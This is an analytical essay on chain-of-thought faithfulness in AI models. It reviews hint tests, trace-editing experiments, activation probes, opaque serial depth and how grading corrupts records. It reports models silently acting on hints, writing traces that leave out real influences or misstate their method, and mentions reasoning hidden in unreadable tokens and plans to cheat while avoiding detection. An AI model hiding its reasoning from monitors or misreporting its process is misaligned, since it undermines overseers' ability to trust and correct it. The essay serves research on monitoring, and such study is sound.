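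Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful, saying that R1 had reasoned to C and then switched because of the code. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the trace argued against using the code. A reader can find support for either verdict. Across R1's traces in general, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer faithful cases than Opus 4.8, and its rate was close to the 39% that Anthropic published in 2025. The newer figures for R1 may therefore be higher partly because newer models did the judging.

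A judge can also look reliable when it isn't. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But most traces in their study didn't mention the hint, so a judge could agree often just by answering "no". Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it found only 31% of the traces that did. The researchers' main results held when they repeated the comparisons on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

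### Silence without concealment

The hint test shows only that something influenced the answer and does not appear in the trace. Anthropic describes reasoning models as very often hiding their true thought processes, which is one possible explanation for the omission.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A trace compresses a computation spread over many layers into a line of prose, and it may describe some of that computation accurately while omitting the hint. To test this, they had three small models write many traces for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With a professor's hint and batches of sixteen, the chance rose to nearly 90% for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was a tag or a black square, the chance barely rose.

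This is weaker support than it looks. If each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 81% chance that at least one of sixteen did. The researchers acknowledge that they may be picking out favourable runs. They reply that the difference between kinds of hint counts against this, but a flat line would also appear if the model almost never mentioned tags or squares. Whatever the explanation, a reader in ordinary use sees only one trace and learns nothing from fifteen others the model might have written.

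Their other experiment is better evidence. They took traces that a model wrote after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint, and gave them back to the model with the hint removed from the question. The hinted answer was still more likely than with the model's original trace. The traces had therefore carried part of the hint's effect, rather than only justifying an answer the model had already fixed.

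*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes how this could happen. Writing a trace involves many small choices, and hidden information can nudge them while each step still looks reasonable. Suppose a medical question mentions a rash that could point to either of two diseases, and the hint favours the second. The model may treat the rash as slightly more typical of the second disease, look for other symptoms that fit, and so reach the hinted answer. Its trace would describe the steps it really used fairly accurately but leave out the hint's influence, and a reader checking for gaps in the logic might find none.

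Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, argues instead that models deliberately leave hints out. Under ordinary instructions, eleven models mentioned a wrong hint in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4%. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it by rereading, even if it had not noticed it when it first answered. The follow-up was also the kind of leading question that Ericsson and Simon warned interviewers about. The 20.7% covers every trial, including those where the hint had no effect and the model therefore had no influence to disclose. In one such trial, a tag gave the meaning of GDP as "General Development Plan", and the model gave the correct meaning without mentioning the tag.

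### Hints and ordinary use

Some of these cues closely resemble what appears in ordinary use. Users often tell a model what they think the answer is, and the files they upload contain comments and metadata, like the code comment in the double-payments example. But Anthropic concedes that its scenarios were somewhat contrived. Multiple-choice quizzes are unlike most real tasks, and its questions were so easy that the models may have been able to answer them without the trace.

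In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested eleven models with two kinds of hint, repeating an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini. Simple hints gave the answer outright, while complex hints required a calculation. For example, the letters might be numbered from A = 0 and the answer given as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which corresponds to C.

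Every model silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than it would have chosen the same wrong answer by chance. With complex hints the excess was at most 5 points, and models that followed one usually wrote out the calculation. This suggests the standard hint test may exaggerate how much a trace omits when an influence takes several steps to act on. It doesn't show that models are disposed to be more open about complex hints, because, as Dhoot and Hao note, a model may have ignored a complex hint because it couldn't decode it.

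In other respects the tests may be too easy. A hint is a short phrase that a model can quote in its trace, and the experimenter knows what to look for. A model that slightly favours some applicants' names over others has no such phrase to quote. A real prompt may contain hundreds of details that could have changed the answer, and the person reading the trace usually has no second run with one of them removed for comparison. Zaman and Srivastava therefore describe the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known intervention, which is useful but covers only part of faithfulness.

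### Weighing a mention against silence

The likelihood ratio shows how much a single trace should change a reader's odds that a cue influenced the answer. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the traces it had influenced. Suppose that 1% of uninfluenced traces also mention it, a figure invented for illustration. A mention then multiplies the odds of influence by 25 ÷ 1, or 25. The cue goes unmentioned in 75% of influenced traces and 99% of uninfluenced ones, so the absence of a mention multiplies the odds by 75 ÷ 99, or about 0.76.

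If the cue influenced 100 of 1,000 traces, 25 of those 100 would mention it, as would 9 of the other 900. The cue would have influenced 74% of the 34 traces that mention it, compared with 10% of all traces. It would also have influenced 75 of the 966 traces that don't mention it, or about 8%. The absence of a mention would therefore barely lower the chance of influence, a weakness Duolingo's typing program shared.

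Silence is worth more when a model discloses influences more often. The next figures keep the invented 1% and vary the other rate across roughly the range that Young found:

| Influenced traces that mention the cue | A mention multiplies the odds of influence by | Silence multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 40 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 75 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 |

If a model's traces named 90% of the cues that changed its answers, a trace that didn't mention a cue would be good evidence that the cue had no effect. But a reader could rely on this only for a model and a kind of cue that somebody had tested. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate of 89.9% is an average over five kinds of planted hint and doesn't cover influences that nobody has tested.

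How strongly a mention indicates influence depends heavily on the 1% rate of mentions in uninfluenced traces. Hint tests usually don't measure this rate because they discard the cases where the model ignored the cue. Mehta kept those cases, and they suggest that 1% is far too low for a bare mention. When models answered correctly, and so did not follow the hint, they still mentioned it in 39% of trials. That figure is inflated because the instructions in about a third of all the trials told models to look for hints. Still, a model can easily notice a hint, mention it and reject it. If 10% of uninfluenced traces mentioned the cue, a mention would multiply the odds of influence by only 2.5.

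A statement like "the metadata gives B, so I'll answer B" should be much rarer when the metadata had no effect, which makes it stronger evidence of influence than a passing reference to the metadata. Counting only such explicit statements as mentions makes each mention more informative, but it also puts more of the influenced traces in the group with no mention.

Asking models to disclose more can also make each disclosure weaker evidence. When Mehta told models to check the question for hints and report any they found, the models mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment. But they also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 separate trials where the question contained none, so a report was only about one and a half times as likely when a hint was present. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because Mehta detected reports by searching for keywords that included "hint", so a reply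 saying there were no hints could have counted as a report.

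## Causal use: whether the written steps do the work

Causal use is the degree to which an answer depends on the content of the trace. Researchers can measure it by editing the trace and leaving the question unchanged, whereas hint tests change the question and check whether the model mentions the change in its trace. If an experimenter changes 336 to 346 in the pamphlet problem and the model then answers 670 instead of 660, it must have used the written number.

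A trace can affect the answer without being faithful. Suppose a model answers medical questions better after writing "let me consider the patient's history", even when the question contains no history. Removing that sentence would change some answers, though it doesn't describe anything the model did. An accurate trace can also have no effect on the answer. The pupil who multiplied 19 by 6 in his head reported his method accurately, but he wrote it down after he already had the answer.

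The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the trace as faithful by this second test, although it had never mentioned the hint. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the hint experiments of 2023 as evidence against the simplest causal account, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. The question can also affect the answer directly, through the model's activations. Changing the trace helps show how much of the question's influence passes through the written steps.

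### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced several of the tests that researchers still use. They tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. This was before reasoning models, and the traces averaged only four sentences. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of all Huhulians have at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

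In one test, the researchers cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If a model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably did little to determine it. The results varied greatly between tasks. In this selection, the last column is roughly the share of early answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace:

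| Questions | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Early answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |
| Many school and university subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |

On the logic questions, the written steps often changed the model's answer but hardly ever improved its score, so a model can depend on its steps without benefiting from them.

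An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have computed it before writing the steps, or it may have a quick method and a written method that usually agree on easy questions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied a simple form of the test to 100 school mathematics problems, counting a trace as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to reply with only a number. GPT-5.2 scored 54%, DeepSeek-V3.2 44%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 26%. But a model that can do the arithmetic without writing it out will score badly on this test even if its written answers follow from its traces at every step.

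One of Mehta's results also looks like a measurement fault. Claude's score rose from 27% with one trace per problem to 89% with five. Each trace came from the same prompt and settings and was scored separately, so writing more should hardly have changed the average.

Lanham and colleagues also inserted errors. In the Huhulian trace, they changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. When the answer follows from the inserted error, the model almost certainly used the altered step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it, which requires using the rest of the trace or the question. Both cases count as a lack of dependence in this test.

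A third test checks whether the exact wording of the trace carries hidden information. Another model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Its accuracy barely changed on almost all the tasks, so the benefit of the trace probably didn't come from a code in its phrasing. A code could still survive rewording if, for instance, it lay in the order of the options. The result is also weak evidence about today's reasoning models, which have had far more training on long traces.

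Lanham and colleagues were cautious about what these tests establish because they had no separate way to see how the model reached its answers. They also noted that a trace written after the model has settled on an answer may still be faithful. They tested whether the answer depended on the trace because, they reasoned, a trace has fewer ways to be unfaithful if the model had not yet settled on an answer when it wrote the trace.

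### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed single sentences from the written steps of sixteen models on up to six tasks, and asked for the answer again each time. They call the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". They also gave the model one sentence alone, and they call the share of times it still gave its original answer "sufficiency".

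Removing a sentence from GPT-5.4's steps changed its answer 0.1% of the time when it judged whether a review was positive or negative, and 8.8% of the time on school mathematics. The rates were 14.8% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 39.8% and 91.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and about 88% on both tasks for OpenAI's o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" steps, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems is what makes steps matter.

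They add a middle category, "scaffolding", for models that need written steps even though no single step seems necessary. Kimi K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without them, yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

The low figures are weaker evidence than they appear that the written steps are decorative. One review in the study read "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it, and the researchers could remove any one of them without changing the verdict. But the review was still in the prompt, so the model could have reached the verdict again from the review alone. Steps can also repeat each other. If two sentences each contain enough information for the verdict, removing either one won't change it, though removing both might.

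Two independent routes to the answer are enough to explain a necessity of 0.1%. If either route leads to the answer by itself, removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore mistaken when they reply that such a low necessity would imply at least a thousand independent routes, which would be absurd for a short review.

Some of the high figures look wrong for another reason. With a review and one sentence of its own reasoning as input, o4-mini gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. There are two possible verdicts, so random guessing would match the original about half the time. Most likely, the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the reply and counted that as a changed verdict. The same fault would inflate o4-mini's necessity score.

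Kimi's direct answers have this problem too. Without written steps, it judged about 3% of the reviews correctly, and almost none in follow-up tests. The researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that the format wasn't the cause, but a model that couldn't judge reviews should still have been right about half the time by guessing. They had already found a measurement fault in a news-sorting task, where a program that looked for the wrong keywords gave Claude 27% accuracy and 73% necessity. Correcting the program changed these to 86% and 3.5%.

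The study also can't test OpenAI's raw traces because the company withholds them, so the sentences removed from GPT-5.4 and o4-mini must have come from their visible replies.

The researchers also wrote their own reviews to test the models. Removing a sentence of Claude's reasoning changed its verdict 3% of the time when the review had a single telling word, and 35% of the time when the review was mixed, such as one that described terrible acting but a beautiful story. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. Individual sentences seem to matter more when the model has conflicting evidence to weigh.

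### Letting the model continue

If the model continues writing after a deletion, the deleted idea may come back. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate a key idea later in the trace. An unchanged answer is then weak evidence about whether the idea mattered, because the idea was still in the trace. The researchers propose intervening repeatedly until the idea stays out of the whole trace before measuring the effect on the answer.

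In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how much each sentence in a model's written reasoning affected its final answer. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each problem they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, which gave twenty traces averaging 144 sentences. They restarted the model 100 times from just before each sentence and compared the runs in which it wrote something different with runs that kept the original sentence. They counted a sentence as important if replacing it changed how often the model reached each final answer.

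One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first used a natural shortcut, multiplying five digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. It got 419,430, worked out that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, and eventually found the leading zero it had wrongly counted.

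Replacing the thirteenth sentence greatly reduced the model's chance of solving the problem. Cutting the trace short at that point and looking at the model's answer doesn't reveal this effect, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion and can't answer correctly. Judging the steps by these early answers therefore makes the later calculations look important, although the decision to do them may have mattered more.

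Across the twenty traces, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did sums. Once a trace includes a plan to convert a number, the model will usually do the conversion whichever words it uses. The finding is good evidence that some sentences affect the course of a long trace. But it comes from one fairly small model and from problems selected because the outcome was uncertain. The researchers also left out everything after the point where the model's answer was effectively fixed.

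### Whether later steps matter less

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether steps lose influence towards the end of a trace. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 100 questions each on matching brackets, simple logic about invented creatures, and school mathematics. They put an error in one step, removed everything after it, and measured how much the model's margin fell, where the margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one.

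influence = (margin with the intact trace − margin with the altered trace) ÷ size of the intact margin × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the influence is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the influence is −50, and the altered trace has made the model more confident in the right answer.

On mathematics, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder both averaged about 96 and Gemma 2 averaged 61, so all three depended heavily on their traces. On the logic questions, DeepSeek-Coder averaged 84 and Llama 21 in the results tables, though the paper's text swaps the two figures. Gemma got 99% of the logic questions right but averaged −52, meaning it was more confident in the right answer after a trace that ended in an error than after a complete and correct one. The error, the removal of the later steps, or both may have raised its confidence. The experiment always made the two changes together, so it can't separate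 their effects.

Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the trace, after which steps have little influence or a harmful one. They define the horizon as the step whose corruption has the largest average effect, so any set of results would yield one. In their table, the horizon ranges from 63% of the way through, for DeepSeek-Coder on mathematics, to the last step, for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on logic, which leaves no later steps in which influence could decline. They also acknowledge that a late step may score low because the earlier steps already contained enough to determine the answer.

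### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can compare its written account with its computation. Anthropic did this for a Claude model adding 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at roughly 92, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

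The model described a correct way to add the numbers, but it hadn't added them that way. It gave this explanation on request, not as part of working out the answer, so the case shows that such explanations can misreport how a model did even simple arithmetic. A model that writes "carry the 1" on its way to an answer may still be using those words to reach it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another method not taught in school, this time in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers as points along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and the researchers propose that they add by rotating along it, like the hand of a clock. An ordinary written trace would not mention a helix, so it can show which numbers the model added but not how it added them.

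In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to estimate when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had reached their answers while writing out their reasoning. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activations. They also interrupted the trace and forced the model to answer. Finally, they gave the text so far to a third model, the monitor, which had to identify which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

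The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU mainly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved together.

The researchers measured this by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy as the trace went on. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a substantial gap remained on the hard questions.

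One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Another question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction changed when the trace discussed the differences between the two versions at the thirty-eighth step.

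Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative", but a good candidate who knows an answer may also check the other options before moving on. The trace about the New World Order was misleading mainly because it expressed uncertainty that the activations did not show, though its remarks about the four options may all have been accurate.

A probe also shows only that the answer can be predicted from the activations, and the model may not be using that information. In the study by Ye and colleagues, a probe predicted how deeply a set of brackets was nested from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although Gemma got every bracket question wrong. The case for early commitment in R1 is stronger because forced answers agreed with the probe. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% also kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping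 at 80% confidence saved half the tokens for a similar loss of accuracy, so traces on hard questions contain a good deal of unneeded text too.

Words such as "wait" were fairly informative. Boppana and colleagues compared the MMLU traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout with the rest. Backtracking, sudden realisations and second thoughts appeared in about 2% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% in the others. This difference supports reading them as signs of real uncertainty, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts. The researchers also found that neither the activations nor the text consistently changed first.

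### The same task for a stronger model

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, the trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. When they tested sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, the trace changed fewer answers on easier sums for a given model size, and fewer answers in larger models for a given sum. Boppana and colleagues similarly found that the answers of smaller versions of R1 were harder to predict at the start of a trace than the full model's.

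A model that needs to write its steps today may have a successor that can do the same task without them. The successor may still write the steps, because its training rewarded long traces or because users like to see them. Both models would produce much the same text, but the older model would be using it to reach the answer, while the successor would only be reporting or justifying its answer. Tests of causal use on an old model are a poor guide to a new one unless the task is still hard for the new model.

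### When the text has to carry the computation

The strongest argument for relying on traces is that some tasks are too long for any current model to do without writing. This is because a result from a late layer can return to the bottom layer only as written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate step that people can read. If a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than that, some of the chain has to appear in the text.

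Suppose a model is asked to start with 9 and find the twentieth result of repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or multiplying it by 3 and adding 7 if it is odd. The sequence begins 34, 17, 58, 29, and the model must know each number to tell which rule applies next. Suppose also that it can do only four steps before writing something down. It could write 29 after four steps, 74 after eight, 184 after twelve and 76 after sixteen, and then give the answer, 32. It can leave out the numbers in between, but it can't get from 9 to 32 without writing anything. An experimenter who changed 74 to 75 in the trace should expect a different answer.

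This is why many safety researchers are less troubled by hint tests than the results might suggest. A model can act on "the answer is A" within a single pass, so it doesn't have to write the hint down. A plan to cheat on a test and avoid detection might take many steps that depend on earlier ones, and then the model would have to write some of them down. METR's description of the trace as a scratchpad fits this argument, as do Dhoot and Hao's results with hints that needed a calculation.

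To apply the argument, we need to know how much a model can do without writing anything down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models. A task longer than the limit must use the text, but a shorter one may use it too. The limits also count elementary operations inside the network, and nobody has a simple way to convert these into human steps such as halving a number or thinking of an excuse.

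Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure that a developer can calculate from a model's design before training it. Among models with downloadable weights, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years, which is reassuring because abilities have grown much faster. But a design change could raise it abruptly, for instance by letting a model pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. Because ordinary training doesn't affect the measure, it can't be used to tell whether training has changed what the words mean, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend using it alongside direct tests of whether people can read the traces.

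A model could also carry a necessary result in a form that nobody recognises. In the number example, it could write "river" instead of 74 and treat "river" as 74 later on. Changing the word would still change the answer, but a reader would learn nothing from it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes researchers training a model to reason in special tokens that are not human language, with the aim of making it more efficient. The work shows that a reasoning trace does not have to consist of readable words.

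Even a readable trace may contain only the part of the process that had to be written out, and omit influences such as the patient's age in Bürger and colleagues' example. The argument from necessity applies to long chains of steps, but a preference or prejudice that takes effect in a single pass can influence every step without appearing in any.

### Meaningless text that helps

Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots to test whether the benefit of a trace might come from the extra forward passes rather than its content. The dots gave no improvement over having no trace, and on some tasks the model did slightly worse.

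Later models can benefit somewhat from such filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports tests in which models had to recall two numerical facts and add them without writing any steps. Fifty dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and fifty counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question didn't help, which fits how these models work, since activations computed before the question appears can't depend on it.

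The effect of filler can depend on its type as well as on the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters on three artificial tasks. Every type of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with the arithmetic task. On the third task, multiplying four-digit numbers, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it almost to zero. A real trace always did better than filler.

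Filler tokens, such as dots, let the model do more computation in parallel, because each extra token adds another set of activations. They don't let it do more steps in sequence, because a dot that would have appeared whatever the model computed carries no result back to the bottom layer. Dots might help a model look up two facts at once, but they wouldn't help it get past the limit on unwritten steps in the number example.

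Training can help a model make more use of filler. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which researchers replaced meaningful words in the training data with filler, and the models could still solve the questions. Other researchers have trained models with "pause" tokens that give them more time to compute before answering.

These results complicate the simplest test of causal use, which compares answers with and without a trace. Some of the difference may come from the extra passes, regardless of what the text contains. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length is a better comparison, but it can still mislead if the filler confuses the model, as the animals and fruits did. Changing one number in a working trace avoids the problem, because the length stays the same and the experimenter knows which answer should follow.

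## What happens to a record when it is graded

Benny became good at matching the answer key because he had to match it to reach the next unit, so the marking changed what he practised. Any record can be affected this way once something depends on it, even one that used to be good evidence.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued in the 1970s that the more people use a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. Social scientists call this Campbell's law, and school test scores were one of his examples.

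The law applies even when nobody cheats. Suppose a test covers fractions with 40 multiple-choice questions. A teacher can raise her class's scores by teaching fractions well. She can also drop the topics that never come up, drill the layouts the test always uses, and show pupils how to rule out silly options. If her job depends on the scores, she has a reason to do all of these, and the drilling will probably raise scores sooner than good teaching will. Scores go up, but more of the high scores now come from pupils who can't do fractions, so a high score is weaker evidence that a pupil can.

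### A second test of the same content

Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in the knowledge or skill behind them. Researchers can look for it by giving pupils a second test of the same content, one that nobody has prepared them for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics, for example, should do well on both.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tried this in a large, poor urban school district that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district gave its third-graders a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and each extra 0.1 is worth about a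 month of school. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The official results dropped when the test changed and then fully recovered, but scores on the old test showed no such recovery. The publisher had set the old test's averages seven years before Test B's. On newer averages, the 3.83 becomes 3.7, about six months below the Test B result. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

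Teachers in 1986 had been preparing pupils for Test C, so that year's score of 4.25 was probably inflated too. The fall on Test C between 1986 and 1990 therefore doesn't show that the later pupils knew less.

To check whether pupils had made less effort on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils another version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. The median scores differed by no more than a month. Lower effort should have reduced the scores on the second version, although recent practice could have hidden a small effect. The ethnic make-up of the schools had hardly changed on average. The researchers also wrote a third test covering the same content with open-ended questions and questions that had several right answers. They used results from two other districts to adjust the scores for the harder formats, but pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower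 than on Test B in mathematics and 7 lower in reading.

The evidence for reading is less consistent. Among pupils who took Tests B and C in 1990, the median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and 16 points lower on Test C, but the median reading scores on the two tests were nearly the same.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and points out that this experiment involved an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The anonymity prevents anyone from checking how well the tests matched, but it was a condition of getting the data, and another district pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk. The results also cover only one grade in one place. Still, the comparisons within the district are hard to explain without inflation, at least in mathematics,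 though they don't show how teachers produced it. Koretz and colleagues infer from the scores that teachers were concentrating on material specific to Test B. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, later wrote in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that when schools tested only simple skills, teachers did not spend time on more demanding thinking.

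### Reflections written for a marker

Researchers can check a mathematics score with another mathematics test, but a marker has little to check a reflective commentary against, so she can reward only what is on the page, such as an early mistake and the lesson the student drew from it. A student who found the essay easy and never changed her mind may get a poor mark for an honest commentary, and would do better to invent a struggle.

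"Faking it or hating it", a 2007 article by Valerie Hobbs, is about compulsory reflection in the training of English-language teachers. Work of this kind can show that some students write for the assessor, but not how many do. The students in Wonkhe's focus groups who signed untrue declarations about AI had a similar incentive, since they might have lost marks by being honest.

A graded commentary can still be true, and grading may prompt reflection from students who otherwise wouldn't reflect. But it also leads more students to write the expected story when it didn't happen to them, so a marker learns less from reading that story.

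### Rewarding only the final answer

AI developers also use reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour they want. They may reward only the final answer, or score the trace as well. They may also train the model's visible replies in ways that indirectly affect the trace. These methods should affect faithfulness differently.

If the reward depends only on the answer, training gives a model no incentive to make its trace look respectable or to hide its use of a hint, but no incentive to make the trace accurate either. Training should therefore make the written steps matter more on tasks where the model needs them, while on tasks where a shortcut works they can become irrelevant.

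Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found roughly this pattern. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and compared its traces before and after. To measure causal importance, they cut each trace short at every token, made the model answer, and calculated:

causal importance = average distance between the answer's probability after the shortened trace and its probability after the full trace

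A score of zero means the model was as likely to give its answer before writing the trace as after it. The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question. This measure, which they call sufficiency, fell on 17 tasks.

The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On a geometry task, for example, the model learned to write out slopes and line equations, then calculate where the lines met. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, it gave more correct answers while its traces shrank to vague plans. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well, so the reward had done little to encourage the model to use its written steps.

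These results come from a small model that had not had this kind of training before, and the traces' causal importance did not fall in 21 of the tasks. They are good evidence that rewarding answers doesn't guarantee useful traces, but they don't show that it usually damages them.

A stronger claim appears in the study by Basu and Chakraborty, who write that standard reinforcement learning reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points because it rewards only correct answers. The figures come from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who began a model's trace with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model continue. Suppose a model would normally answer 42, and the planted argument leads to 40. If the model follows the argument and answers 40, it counts as faithful. If it answers 42 without mentioning that anything was wrong, it counts as unfaithful. Han and colleagues compared published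 versions of two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 66% |
| Worked examples | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59% | not reported |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

The drops of 14 and 10 points are between the second and fourth rows. Reinforcement learning alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged, so it doesn't always cause a drop. Han and colleagues also describe the usual rewards as scoring the output's format as well as the answer, so these aren't clean examples of rewarding only the answer.

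The measure also counts a model as faithful only if its conclusion or answer changes after the researchers plant the argument. A model that openly points out the error and returns to 42 fails, so training that made a model better at catching mistakes could lower its score. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because across the twelve models in the main study, models failed more often because of unexplained contradictions than because nothing changed.

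Basu and Chakraborty's results seem to point the other way, since the models they classed as trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning depended most on individual sentences. But their study compared different companies' models rather than one model before and after training, and some of its highest scores look like measurement faults. The two studies also measured "faithfulness" differently. Han and colleagues tested whether a model responds coherently to a planted argument, while Basu and Chakraborty tested whether deleting a sentence changes the answer. Training could increase one kind of faithfulness and reduce the other.

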